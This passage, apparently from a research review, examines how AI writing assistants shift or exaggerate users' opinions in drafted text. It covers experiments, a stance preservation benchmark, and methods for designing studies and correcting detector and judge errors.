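*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, by Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), found something similar in Argentina. People were less confident in altered answers than in their real ones, even when they had not detected the change. Unlike in Sweden, altering the answers did not change how people intended to vote. The confidence result suggests that researchers could ask users of drafting assistants how confident they are in each claim in a text, as well as whether they approve of the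 text, since low confidence may reveal claims they have accepted but do not really hold.

Even after editing an AI draft, people may approve text that differs from what they would have written. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied 81 people writing texts in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows and apology letters. Participants wrote some of these alone. For others, they supplied the details and then spent at least two minutes editing an AI draft to sound like themselves. They thought the edited texts matched their style as well as the ones they wrote alone. Editing did bring the drafts closer to the participants' own style, as measured by a program that compares writing styles, but the results were still closer to AI text than to the participants' own writing.

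The participants may have been right to disagree with the program, which measures statistical habits that a writer may not care about. It also compared texts from different tasks, so a participant's edited vows may have differed from her unaided apology for good reason. Baumler and colleagues take this possibility seriously, but it defends participants' judgments of style better than their judgments of substance. A writer's own judgment may be all that determines whether a sentence "sounds like" her. But if she rates her support for a bill at 60 and signs a letter demanding its immediate passage, the rating and the letter conflict whether or not she minds.

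Approval can also be short-lived. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real chatbot use, describes about 50 cases in which users sent partners, relatives and former partners messages that an AI had drafted or coached them through. Many soon regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me." These cases cannot show how common regret is, because satisfied users have less reason to come back and report. Some users may also have disowned messages that had accurately expressed what they meant, because the messages turned out badly.

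### The case for believing the writers

About half of the writers who preferred the AI's paragraph said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. That is roughly a third of all cases, and many of these writers could well be right.

But when Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions with the writers' self-descriptions, they found that the drafts made those impressions less accurate overall. Accuracy fell even though any reluctance among readers to place strangers near the ends of a scale would have favored drafts that exaggerate.

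Larger losses in other cases could still hide gains for the writers who felt better represented. Researchers could check by measuring accuracy separately for writers who gave this reason and writers who preferred the AI's text for other reasons, such as clarity. If AI assistance brought readers' impressions of the first group closer to those writers' self-descriptions, a writer's stated reason for approving a draft would be useful evidence of fidelity, even though a click on "accept" is not.

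### Telling writers about the distortion

A second experiment, with 669 new writers, tested whether writers approved the drafts only because they did not know how readers would see them. It used pop-up disclaimers, which writers had to acknowledge before they could edit the AI's paragraph and again before they chose between the two versions.

The researchers wrote three disclaimers, based on the effects that the earlier writers had found most and least acceptable. In the first, they told 160 writers that AI assistance makes writing seem clearer and more relevant. In the second, they told 154 writers that it makes people seem more extreme in their political opinions and less open to changing their views. The third, shown to 185 writers, listed all four effects. The remaining 170 saw no disclaimer.

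None of the disclaimers changed how writers behaved. Writers still preferred the AI's text, and even those who had just read that it would make them look more extreme did not edit it more. Warnings also failed in Williams-Ceci's experiment with slanted assistants, but those writers could not see the arguments the assistant left out. In this experiment, writers could see the whole draft and were told what was likely to be wrong with it.

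However, the disclaimers described an average. A writer who learns that AI tends to make people seem extreme still has to decide whether her own draft does this, and in which sentence. She may reasonably conclude that the warning applies to others, or she may believe it and accept the exaggeration because it makes the paragraph clearer. Researchers could test which explanation is right by marking the sentence "this must end now" and asking her whether she meant it.

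The experiment could also have missed a modest benefit. With roughly 160 writers in each group making three choices apiece, a real change of 5 percentage points in their preferences would often not be statistically significant. The researchers did not collect readers' ratings this time, so they could tell whether writers who saw a disclaimer made more edits, but not whether they made better ones. The results do rule out the possibility that the disclaimer turned most writers into careful editors.

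### Essays on money and happiness

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* let people use an assistant however they liked, whereas the writers in the experiments above all had to produce their own paragraph and then consider an AI version. The researchers recruited 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and gave the other 55 access to a chatbot running GPT-4o mini. The instructions suggested treating the chatbot as a writing partner, and the software recorded every exchange.

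People varied widely in how they used the model. Twelve refused to have it generate any of their essay, and others only asked it for information or advice. The researchers classed 28 of the 55 as light users and 27 as heavy users. Light users were those who estimated that the model had generated less than 40 percent of their text, and the researchers checked the estimates against the transcripts.

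A second model, GPT-4o, judged whether each essay answered yes, answered no or stayed neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9 percent higher, in relative terms, among the heavy users than in the group without AI. If 40 percent of the unaided essays had been neutral, about 68 percent of the heavy users' essays would have been. Heavy users also said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as people who wrote alone. This is another sign that satisfaction is a poor test of whether a text is faithful.

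The figure of 68.9 percent is not an estimate of steering, because people chose how heavily to use the chatbot. Random assignment made the group of 55 comparable to the group of 45, but it did not make the 27 heavy users comparable to the 45, who included both people who would have used a chatbot heavily and people who would not have used one at all. Someone with no strong opinion about money and happiness may be more inclined to let a chatbot write the essay, and would probably have written a neutral one anyway. The researchers settled on the two categories after a small pilot and before analyzing the results, which kept them from choosing a cutoff to suit the results but did not remove the difference between heavy users and the comparison group.

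The table shows two imaginary worlds in which half of all people would use the chatbot heavily if they had it. The percentages are shares of neutral essays.

| Group | Chatbot changes nothing | Chatbot makes heavy users neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Would-be heavy users, writing alone | 68% | 40% |
| Would-be light users, writing alone | 12% | 40% |
| Whole group without AI | 40% | 40% |
| Heavy users with the chatbot | 68% | 68% |
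| Light users with the chatbot | 12% | 40% |
| Whole group with access | 40% | 54% |

In both worlds, the figure is 68 percent for heavy users and 40 percent for the group without AI, which is close to the published result. That result could therefore have occurred even if the chatbot changed nobody's essay. The randomized comparison is between everyone with access, including the twelve who refused, and everyone without. It shows no difference in the first world and a 14-point difference in the second. Half of the group with access were heavy users, so if light use has no effect, the effect on heavy users is 14 divided by 0.5, or 28 points. Velez and colleagues made the same kind of adjustment for people who never encountered their covert chatbot's arguments.

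The light users help distinguish an effect of heavy AI use from selection, in which people already inclined to neutrality chose to use AI heavily. If selection explained everything, the light users would be much less neutral than the group without AI, because the people inclined to neutrality would all be among the heavy users. The researchers found that the light users' essays resembled the unaided ones in overall meaning, and that the two groups gave similar answers about the writing. This suggests a real effect on the heavy users, but essays can be similar in overall meaning and still differ in neutrality, and 28 people are too few to settle the question.

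The opening questionnaire asked participants about their writing habits and their attitudes to AI but not their views on money and happiness, so nobody can check whether the heavy users were undecided from the start. A neutral essay may also reflect its writer's views faithfully. "It depends" is a sensible answer to this question, and some people may have reached it by talking the subject through with the chatbot. The direction of the result is the opposite of what Röttger and colleagues found, though the tasks, models and measures all differed.

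The randomized comparison would need a larger experiment. With 55 and 45 people, the standard error of the difference in the second world is about 10 percentage points, so chance could easily hide a 14-point effect or create the appearance of one. Detecting it reliably would take nearly 200 people in each group. To learn which uses of an assistant are risky, researchers could also assign the use at random, having some participants request a complete draft and others only ask questions. Some would ignore the instruction, as the twelve who refused to let the chatbot write for them probably would have, so the analysis should keep everyone in their assigned group.

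## Testing models on fixed inputs

Experiments with human writers are slow and expensive, and companies may replace the models before anyone publishes the results. Researchers can run a cheaper test without human participants. They give a model a known position or a finished human draft, along with an instruction, and compare the output with the input. They can run the same inputs through every new model as soon as it is released.

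This test measures only what a model writes before a user reviews it, not how much the model steers what the user endorses. But the test result will be close to the actual steering if users change little, and Röttger and colleagues found that the writers they studied left 77 percent of drafts unedited.

### Editing essays from 2021

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, by the team that ran the experiment on money and happiness, tested how models edit. It used a public collection of essays that 86 university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student argued for or against self-driving cars, as if for the opinion page of a local newspaper. A human expert then commented on the draft, and the student revised it.

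The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model. The students' revisions are a good baseline because they show what each writer did with the same advice but without AI. If the researchers had compared the models' versions only with the first drafts, they would have counted every change as a distortion, including the ones the expert had asked for.

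Each model edited the essays under five instructions: a general revision, a minimal edit, a grammar correction, a completion and an expansion. The researchers also ran all five without the expert's comments.

The researchers used embeddings to measure changes in content. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that a model computes from a text. Developers train the model so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The numbers can be treated as coordinates that place each text at a point in embedding space, and the distance between a draft and its revision shows how much the text changed. The students' revisions moved short distances in many directions. The models' revisions moved further, mostly in the same direction, and ended up in a region that contained none of the students' essays.

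The models also changed the essays' vocabulary more than the students did. The researchers measured this with Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares how often each word appears before and after editing. It is 0 if two texts use the same words in the same proportions, and it rises as their vocabularies differ more. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. The Claude model, which distorted the essays least, averaged 0.476 for general revisions, and many of GPT-5 mini's revisions scored above 0.7.

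Some of the published examples show whether a claim changed, which neither measure does. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons," so perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. When the researchers asked for a grammar edit, the Claude model wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits." The model kept the student's conclusion but reversed the reason for it, so the reason no longer supports the conclusion. It also dropped "perhaps" and added that America would be ready once it could introduce the cars efficiently.

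A grammar edit can also weaken a commitment without reversing it. Another student concluded that self-driving cars would be "more of a hindrance to society than a help." GPT-5 mini's grammar edit made this "likely" and limited it to "the near term." The edit also added a recommendation to continue testing the technology, whereas the student had wanted the effort spent on ordinary cars and on educating drivers.

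The instructions explain some of the changes. The prompt for a "minimal" edit told the model to "rewrite this essay" at a similar length. The Claude model followed that wording, and its minimal edits changed the vocabulary more than its general revisions did (0.570 against 0.476). These results are therefore poor evidence that models ignore requests for minimal edits.

A model given both the grammar prompt and the expert's comments had conflicting instructions, because the expert often asked for better evidence or clearer claims. On one embedding measure, the grammar edits by Gemini and GPT-5 mini moved the essays about three times as far with the comments as without them. The version without comments is the fairest test of whether a model can correct grammar without changing the content, and the shifts in that version were small.

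### What distance in embedding space measures

An essay's substance can change even when the revision stays close to the original in embedding space. In a first draft, one student described a crash that injured friends on their way to a birthday party, weighed the arguments for and against self-driving cars, and ended wary of them. The student's revision kept most of the wording but added a new thesis, that society should not popularize the cars, and an argument about lost jobs. GPT-5 mini's general revision of the same draft supported their "continued development and careful integration". The student and the model moved the essay toward opposite conclusions, which distance alone would not show.

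Embedding similarity can depend more on wording than on facts. *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) tested a small embedding model on 8,327 sets of three texts: an original, a near-copy with one fact changed, and a rewrite meant to preserve every fact. One near-copy, for example, changed magnesium to beryllium in a text about particles moving near a magnesium surface. In 99.58 percent of the sets, the model placed the near-copy closer to the original than it placed the rewrite. The average cosine similarity to the original was 0.992 for the near-copies and 0.827 for the rewrites.

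The rewrites were about five times as long as the originals, which made the test harder. But even among the quarter of rewrites that grew least, the altered copy was closer by an average of 0.12.

Embeddings can also miss which side a text takes, so a letter for a bail bill and a letter against it may have similar embeddings. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, used embedding models to find arguments for or against particular claims. Of the arguments returned by the best of their three models, 39.7 percent were on the right topic but the wrong side. Extra training reduced this to 2 percent, so the fault is not inherent in embeddings, but researchers should expect it from a standard model.

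*Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) cites evidence that texts' embeddings become more alike as the texts get longer. A model that lengthens every essay may therefore seem to make the essays' arguments more similar when it has only made the essays longer.

The models' edits could thus share a direction largely because they change style in similar ways. One student wrote that not having to pay attention while driving "is cool," and GPT-5 mini's grammar edit changed this to "sounds appealing." Similar changes across 86 essays would move them all the same way without altering a claim. The models' general revisions also cut pronouns by 40 to 60 percent and used at least 57 percent more adjectives, while the students' revisions changed the use of most kinds of word by less than 5 percent.

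A follow-up study could have people rewrite some essays in formal prose and have the original writers confirm that every claim survived. The distance those essays moved would show how much of the shift style alone can explain. A more direct test would be to have readers rate how strongly each version supports self-driving cars, without telling them who revised it. The researchers concluded from examples that the models pushed the essays toward support, and these ratings would show how often and how far.

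### Human and AI peer reviews

The same researchers also examined the peer reviews of papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. Reviewers have good reason to be careful, because the conference forbids them to generate reviews with AI and senior colleagues can see who wrote each one. The detector Pangram still labeled 21 percent of the reviews as AI-generated.

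The researchers chose about 9,000 papers that each had one review classed as fully human and one classed as fully AI-generated. A language model then identified up to three strengths and three weaknesses in each review, using a fixed list of categories. The table gives the share of reviews that mentioned each point, calculated from the published figures.

| Point mentioned | Human reviews | AI reviews |
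|---|---|---|
| Clarity as a strength | 17% | 12% |
| Lack of clarity as a weakness | 14% | 6% |
| Reproducibility as a strength | 2% | 4% |
| Scalability as a weakness | 3% | 7% |

AI reviews also gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 against 4.13 on a scale from 0 to 10. The abstract reports a difference of a full point, but the paper's averages differ by 0.3.

Comparing two reviews of the same paper rules out the explanation that people used AI for better papers, but it doesn't make the reviewers comparable. Someone who hands a review to a chatbot may be busier, less expert or more lenient than a colleague who writes their own, and might have said less about clarity anyway. The AI reviews could also reflect instructions that outsiders haven't seen, such as to concentrate on scalability.

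A fixed-input test could separate these explanations. Reviewers would write down their criticisms and scores, and a model would turn those notes into a full review. Researchers could then count the criticisms the model kept, dropped or added. Without such a test, the comparison shows that the two kinds of review emphasize different things, but not that AI changed any reviewer's judgment.

### The stance preservation rate

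A test that starts from a stated position avoids many of the problems with embeddings, because researchers can check whether the output expresses the same position. Liu and colleagues built one from 112 debate propositions, such as "We should increase fuel tax." For each proposition, they gave a model one of five stances: agree strongly, agree, neutral, disagree or disagree strongly. The model had to write an argument of at most 100 words that fitted the stance without naming it. In a separate call, without the context of the first, the same model read the argument and chose which of the five stances it expressed.

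The experiment used 100 trials for each stance on each proposition, which produced 56,000 arguments per model. The results for each proposition form a five-by-five table called a transition matrix. The entry T<sub>ij</sub> is the probability that an argument written from stance i comes out as stance j. The diagonal from top left to bottom right gives the probability that each stance is preserved. A perfect model would have 1 in every diagonal cell and 0 everywhere else.

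The stance preservation rate is the average of the diagonal:

stance preservation rate = (T<sub>11</sub> + T<sub>22</sub> + T<sub>33</sub> + T<sub>44</sub> + T<sub>55</sub>) / 5

Liu and colleagues then average this over all the propositions. Random guessing would score 0.2. The table shows where each stance ended up for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with the diagonal in the second column and the other cells grouped by the kind of change.

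| Stance given | Same stance | Stronger, same side | Weaker or neutral | Neutral to one side | Opposite side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 0.996 | – | 0.002 | – | 0.002 |
| Agree | 0.147 | 0.777 | 0.000 | – | 0.076 |
| Neutral | 0.703 | – | – | 0.297 | – |
| Disagree | 0.136 | 0.863 | 0.000 | – | 0.001 |
| Disagree strongly | 0.982 | – | 0.008 | – | 0.011 |

The model's score is therefore:

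(0.996 + 0.147 + 0.703 + 0.136 + 0.982) / 5 = 2.964 / 5 = 0.593

None of the nine models scored above 0.7 with the standard prompts. Most of the losses fell into three patterns. In polarization, a moderate stance becomes a strong one on the same side. In deviation from neutrality, a neutral stance turns into support or opposition. In flipping, a stance ends up on the opposite side. A pattern's share of all trials is the sum of its cells divided by five, so polarization accounts for (0.777 + 0.863) / 5, or 0.328, of GPT-5.4's trials.

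| Model | Stance preservation rate | Polarization | Deviation from neutrality | Flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.686 | 0.244 | 0.040 | 0.005 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.683 | 0.191 | 0.030 | 0.069 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.593 | 0.328 | 0.059 | 0.018 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.570 | 0.246 | 0.057 | 0.097 |
| GPT-5.4, best settings | 0.775 | 0.119 | 0.079 | 0.008 |

The single score weights all errors equally. GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B have almost the same score, but Llama flips stances about 14 times as often. A legislator who supports a bill would much rather sign a letter that overstates her support than one that opposes the bill, so anyone choosing between these models should compare the kinds of errors they make as well as their scores.

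The score also weights all five stances equally. Suppose 10 percent of an assistant's users hold each of the strong views, 30 percent hold each of the moderate ones, and 20 percent are neutral. Weighting GPT-5.4's diagonal by these shares lowers its score from 0.593 to 0.42, because it does worst on the moderate views, which most of these users hold.

Liu and colleagues tried several remedies. On GPT-4o mini, they gave the model worked examples, shuffled the order of the answer options, had it choose a stance in words before giving a letter, and told it to check its work. None of these changed the score by more than about 0.02. On GPT-5.4, asking the model to check its work as an impartial reviewer raised the score to 0.637, and letting it also reason longer before answering raised it to 0.775. With both changes, "agree" survived 72 percent of the time, up from 15 percent, but neutral stances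 survived less often, falling from 70 to 61 percent.

The model used extra reasoning in both steps, so it may have written more faithful arguments, read them more accurately, or both. Only more faithful arguments would help someone who signs the text.

### Errors in the reading step

A moderate argument that the model misclassifies as strong lowers the score, even though the argument is faithful. To see how often this happened, Liu and colleagues had nine people read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned," 20 for each stance. They treated the most common human answer as correct.

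People judged all 20 of the "disagree" arguments to be moderate disagreement, as intended, but GPT-5.4 classified all 20 as strong disagreement, so the polarization here came entirely from how the model read the arguments. The problem was smaller for the neutral arguments. People judged 15 of the 20 to be neutral, and the model's classification differed from theirs on 13.

The 20 "agree" arguments were supposed to agree that people should abandon AI, but readers took every one as disagreeing. One began, "AI should not be abandoned, but its use should be approached carefully." Anyone who had asked for mild support and signed that text would have endorsed the opposite side.

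According to the human readings, 74 of the 100 arguments preserved their stance. These arguments covered only one proposition, an unusual one for an AI model to write about. Across all 112 propositions, GPT-5.4 flipped "agree" in 7.6 percent of trials, not 100 percent. The check still shows how uncertain the headline score is. Polarization accounts for 0.328 of the 0.407 by which GPT-5.4 falls short of a perfect score. If all of that 0.328 came from misreading the arguments, GPT-5.4's score should be about 0.92.

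Human readers are an imperfect standard because they also disagree about the line between "agree" and "agree strongly". Individual readers matched the group's most common answer 74 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for GPT-5.4.

The single word "agree" also gives a model little information about the user's view. A real user with a mild view would usually explain it, perhaps by saying she supports a bail bill because of court costs but worries about repeat offenders. A faithful draft would include the worry, and readers would see moderate support. The models in this test were given no such reservation, could not name the stance, and had only 100 words. A short list of reasons for one side easily sounds like strong support, whether a person or a model writes it.

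Researchers could have people write arguments under the same rules to find out how much of the polarization comes from the task. If readers recovered "agree" from only half of the human arguments, a perfect score would be an unreasonable target, and the models' results would look less alarming.

However, fuller input does not automatically solve the problem. Röttger and colleagues found that AI made writers seem more extreme by the largest margin when it worked from bullet points, not when it had only a rating. The bullet points gave the writers' main reasons for their opinions, though, and may have left out doubts that the model then had no way to preserve.

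### More neutral or more extreme?

Ordinary assistants seem to have opposite effects in different studies. People who used a chatbot heavily to write about money and happiness produced more neutral essays, but AI-assisted opinion paragraphs seemed more extreme, and moderate stances came out stronger. Several differences between the studies might explain this.

| Text | What the model received | Models | Who judged the position | Result |
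|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays on whether money leads to happiness | Whatever the user asked | GPT-4o mini | An AI model: yes, no or neutral | More neutral |
| Paragraphs on political propositions | The writer's rating, reasons or own paragraph | Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o | People, on a 0–100 scale | More extreme |
| Short arguments on debate propositions | One of five stances | Nine, including GPT-4o mini | The same model: five stances | Moderate stances became stronger |

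A difference between models is unlikely to be the main reason, because GPT-4o mini appears in both sets of results. In the stance test, it turned "agree" into strong agreement 59 percent of the time and left it as "agree" 11 percent of the time. It kept "neutral" 72 percent of the time.

The difference in input is a better explanation. In the political studies, the model usually received a position to argue. The people writing about money often gave it a question or asked for balance. In one published transcript, a heavy user requested an opening "with an objective point of view," then a more subjective passage, and finally a paragraph combining the two. Another supplied the thesis that money is necessary for basic needs but cannot bring true happiness. When a user just asked whether money leads to happiness, the model's output described the relationship as complex.

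Assistants may turn open questions into balanced surveys and stated positions into firm advocacy. Both tendencies would make qualified opinions rarer. Someone who thinks that money mostly leads to happiness could get a neutral essay by asking the question, or a strongly favorable one by stating her view. GPT-4o mini's results fit this account, since it preserved neutral and strong stances far better than moderate ones. But Llama-3.1-8B preserved "agree" 77 percent of the time and "agree strongly" only 37 percent.

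The account also fails to explain why GPT-5 mini softened the student's case against self-driving cars, since the student had stated a firm position. The model may have shifted the text toward its own bias. That would also fit another published example, in which a student who supported the cars had granted that "both sides make valid points," and GPT-5 mini's general revision dropped the concession and called continued deployment "the responsible course." GPT-5.4's reversal of the arguments for abandoning AI fits too. These are only a few cases, all about technology, but such a bias would make users who disagree with it sound milder and users who agree with it sound firmer.

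Some of the conflict could also come from the different measures. A judge choosing between yes, no and neutral would label an essay neutral if it confidently explains why the answer depends on circumstances, but readers rating how confident the writer seems might give the same essay a high score. Some of the neutrality in the money essays may also reflect who chose to use the chatbot heavily.

A single experiment could test these explanations against one another. Researchers would recruit people whose views cover the whole range from strong opposition to strong support, and ask about money and several political propositions. Each person would rate their view, list their reasons and doubts, and write a paragraph. A model would then write from a randomly chosen input: the bare question, the rating, the reasons, the reasons with the doubts, or the full paragraph. The model's texts would all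 be the same length, and human readers would place them on the same 0–100 scale as the people's own paragraphs.

If the input matters most, bare questions will produce neutral texts on every topic, and ratings or reasons will produce stronger ones. If the topic matters most, the money essays will be neutral whatever the input. If the model is pulling texts toward one side, supporters' and opponents' texts will shift in the same direction along the scale. If moderate writers' views are exaggerated because their doubts are missing from the input, adding those doubts should bring the texts closer to the writers' own paragraphs. Researchers could reuse the inputs to test each new model, paying only for new readers.

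## Planning a study and correcting its errors

A legislature can use fixed-input tests to learn whether a model exaggerates, but not whether its staff catch the exaggeration before a letter goes out. The staff office can find that out by running an experiment on its own writing. The table lists the steps of a plan for an office whose aides write letters about pending bills, and the mistake each step prevents.

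| Step | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Before opening the assistant, the writer rates the bill from 0 to 100 and lists reasons and doubts | Crediting the assistant with a view the writer already held |
| Software decides at random whether the writer gets the assistant | Comparing letters that would have differed anyway |
| Software saves each suggestion and the time it appeared | Overlooking ideas that the writer reworded |
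| The office collects the letter as sent | Counting text that the writer later removed |
| Readers score the letter without knowing who had the assistant | Letting readers find what they expect to find |
| The writer rates the bill again some weeks later | Taking a passing change of opinion for a lasting one |

If a member signs a letter that an aide wrote, both should rate the bill at the start, because their views may differ.

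If staff refuse to give up the assistant, the office could randomize which of two assistants they use, but this would only show how the two differ. Röttger and colleagues found that Claude changed readers' impressions of writers by an average of 8.8 points, DeepSeek by 8.7 and ChatGPT by 8.6, across 20 qualities that readers rated from 0 to 100. A comparison of these three would have shown almost no difference, although each distorted readers' impressions considerably.

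Before it collects any letters, the office should also choose one main outcome, such as how firmly readers think a letter takes its side. Röttger's team tested 29 outcomes, so they used a correction that divides the significance level by the number of tests. With that correction, the office would need about twice as many writers to detect the same shift.

### How many writers

The number of writers depends on how much scores vary and how small a shift the office wants to detect:

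writers per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / shift²

SD is the standard deviation of the scores. The 1.96 reflects a 5 percent risk of reporting a shift when there is none, and the 0.84 reflects an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. In Röttger's experiment, AI made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme. For a shift of that size and a standard deviation of 25, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 625 / 20.25, or about 484 writers per group. Because the formula squares the shift, detecting a small shift takes very large groups.

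| Design | Shift to detect | Writers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups, one letter each | 4.5 points | 484 per group |
| Two groups, one letter each | 1 point | 9,800 per group |
| Two groups, adjusting for the writer's first rating | 4.5 points | 310 per group |
| Every writer produces one letter with the assistant and one without | 4.5 points | 194 in total |

The last two rows assume a correlation of 0.6. In the third row, this is the correlation between first ratings and letter scores, and in the fourth, between a writer's two letters. Adjusting for the first rating removes the variation it predicts, which multiplies the required sample by 1 − 0.6², or 0.64. Pairing works because a person who writes forcefully tends to do so in both letters, and subtracting one score from the other removes the effect of that habit. The variance of the difference is 2 × 25² × (1 − 0.6), or 500, so the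 paired design needs 7.84 × 500 / 20.25, or about 194, writers.

If both letters in a pair are about the same bill, someone who uses the assistant first may carry its arguments into the unaided letter, and someone who writes alone first will be less influenced by it, as in Röttger's experiment. Using two different bills avoids this but makes the scores less closely correlated. The third design has neither problem, and the rating takes each writer only a minute or so.

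Few legislatures could recruit hundreds of aides, but a small office can collect more letters from each person. If 40 aides each write five letters with the assistant and five without, in random order, the office gets 200 letters of each kind. With the same correlation of 0.6, those letters are just enough to detect a 4.5-point shift, provided the assistant affects everyone about equally. The result would describe those 40 people and might not hold for another office.

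Aides who sit together may also share suggestions, so those writing unaided may use some of the assistant's ideas. Assigning each team as a whole to one condition would reduce this but require more writers, because colleagues' letters tend to be alike. With teams of ten and a correlation of 0.05 between colleagues' scores, the study would need 1.45 times as many writers (1 + 9 × 0.05).

### What to cut first

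If money is short, the later survey should go first, unless the office is mainly worried about its aides' opinions.

Researchers can next reduce the number of readers per letter. Suppose the letters' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and a single reader's score is typically off by 20 points. Averaging ten readers gives scores with a standard deviation of 21.0, and averaging five gives 21.9. Halving the number of readers would therefore require only about 9 percent more writers for the same precision. Röttger and colleagues also went from ten readers per paragraph to five in a later experiment. Using a single reader would not be worthwhile, since the study would then need 82 percent more writers than with ten.

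The office could then do without the suggestion logs. They help explain how the assistant changed a letter, but comparing the groups is enough to show that it did. The office should keep the random assignment, the blind scoring and the first rating.

Recruiting fewer writers is the most tempting way to save money, but also the most misleading. With 100 writers per group and no adjustment for the first rating, the study would miss a 4.5-point shift about three times in four. An office that detected no shift might then wrongly announce that its assistant does not steer anyone.

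### Correcting a detector's count

Some aides in the unaided group may use a chatbot on their phones. An AI-text detector can estimate how many did, and how much AI text the office was sending out before the study, but the office has to correct the count for the detector's errors. Sensitivity is the share of AI texts that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of human texts that it correctly leaves alone. If p is the true share of AI texts, then:

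flagged share = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

p = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 99 percent flags 25 percent of an office's letters. The true share of AI-written letters is (0.25 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.24 / 0.89, which is about 27 percent. Of every 1,000 letters, about 270 are AI-written, and the detector catches 243 of these. It also wrongly flags about 7 of the 730 human-written letters, for a total of 250 flagged letters.

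When AI text is rare, the correction lowers the estimate instead, because most letters are human and even a low false-alarm rate can account for a large share of those flagged. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. A rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3 percent, but the corrected estimate was 2.4 percent. Its standard error was 3.7 percentage points, mostly because specificity was estimated from only 32 people. An office that checks its detector on a few dozen letters will get a similarly imprecise estimate.

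Specificity is fairly easy to estimate because the office can run the detector on letters it sent before chatbots existed. The best commercial detectors do very well on such tests. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period, while an open detector flagged 1,593. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Pangram 4.1 had no false alarms and detected 96.7 percent of fully AI-written documents. At those rates, the correction would raise a flagged share of 25 percent to only about 26 percent.

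Sensitivity is harder to estimate because it requires texts that the researcher knows are AI-written. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) does not estimate how many AI essays its detectors missed, because the researchers did not know which applicants had used AI. Detectors can also disagree about real documents. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran 500 articles that Pangram had labeled AI-written through another detector, GPTZero, which labeled 108 of them human.

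An office running this experiment knows which letters its aides wrote with the assistant, so it can measure the detector's sensitivity on those letters, including the ones that aides edited heavily. If the office gives its chatbot a member's old speeches to imitate, it should test the detector on such imitations too, as Epoch AI did with three detectors. It also has to decide in advance how to treat a "mixed" verdict. In the study of admissions essays, false alarms rose sharply when the researchers counted "mixed" as AI.

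Detector errors also affect comparisons between AI and human texts, because each group contains some texts that belong in the other. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the formulas for the share of positive results, and of negative ones, that are correct. In the example with 25 percent flagged, 97.1 percent of the flagged letters are AI-written and 96.4 percent of the others are human. If the errors have nothing to do with a letter's content, then:

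measured difference = true difference × (0.971 + 0.964 − 1)

The measured difference is therefore about 93.5 percent of the true one. If AI-written letters score 60 on average and human-written ones 50, the flagged letters will average about 59.7 and the others about 50.4, so a 10-point difference will be measured as 9.35 points. The measured difference shrinks more when AI text is rare. If only 3 percent of letters are AI-written, more than a quarter of the flagged ones will be human-written, and the measured difference will be about 73 percent of the true one.

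Errors that depend on content are more serious, because they can create a difference where none exists. If a detector recognizes AI-written tributes more easily than AI-written attacks, the flagged texts will contain too many tributes, and AI will seem to make people milder. Dividing by 0.935 would enlarge this false difference.

### Letting a language model score the letters

Paying several people to read each letter is expensive, so an office may want to use a language model instead, as Decker did with congressional texts. But the model may share the assistant's slant. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested three judges on a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced text. Their scores averaged +50.1, −62.3 and +15.5 respectively, which places the balanced text somewhat to the left. When an office compares two groups of letters, such an error cancels only if it doesn't vary with the text.

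*Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) reports an error of the second kind. Three small open models labeled 280 tweets as for abortion, against it or neutral. People had labeled 67.5 percent of the tweets as against, but two of the models labeled 43.9 percent that way and the third 27.9 percent, and all three used the neutral label too often. A judge with this error could miss the exaggeration an office is looking for, because it would score a strong letter as a moderate one. Larger models may do better, but an office should check a model before relying on it.

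Model judges also react to style. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) had people and a language model rate 100 human stories and 100 AI stories without knowing who wrote them. People rated the two sets about equally on nine of 11 qualities, while the model rated the AI stories higher on all 11. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five models preferred text with headings, bullet points and similar formatting by 17 to 40 percentage points more than people did. That comparison used only 30 pairs of texts, but it is easy to remove formatting before scoring.

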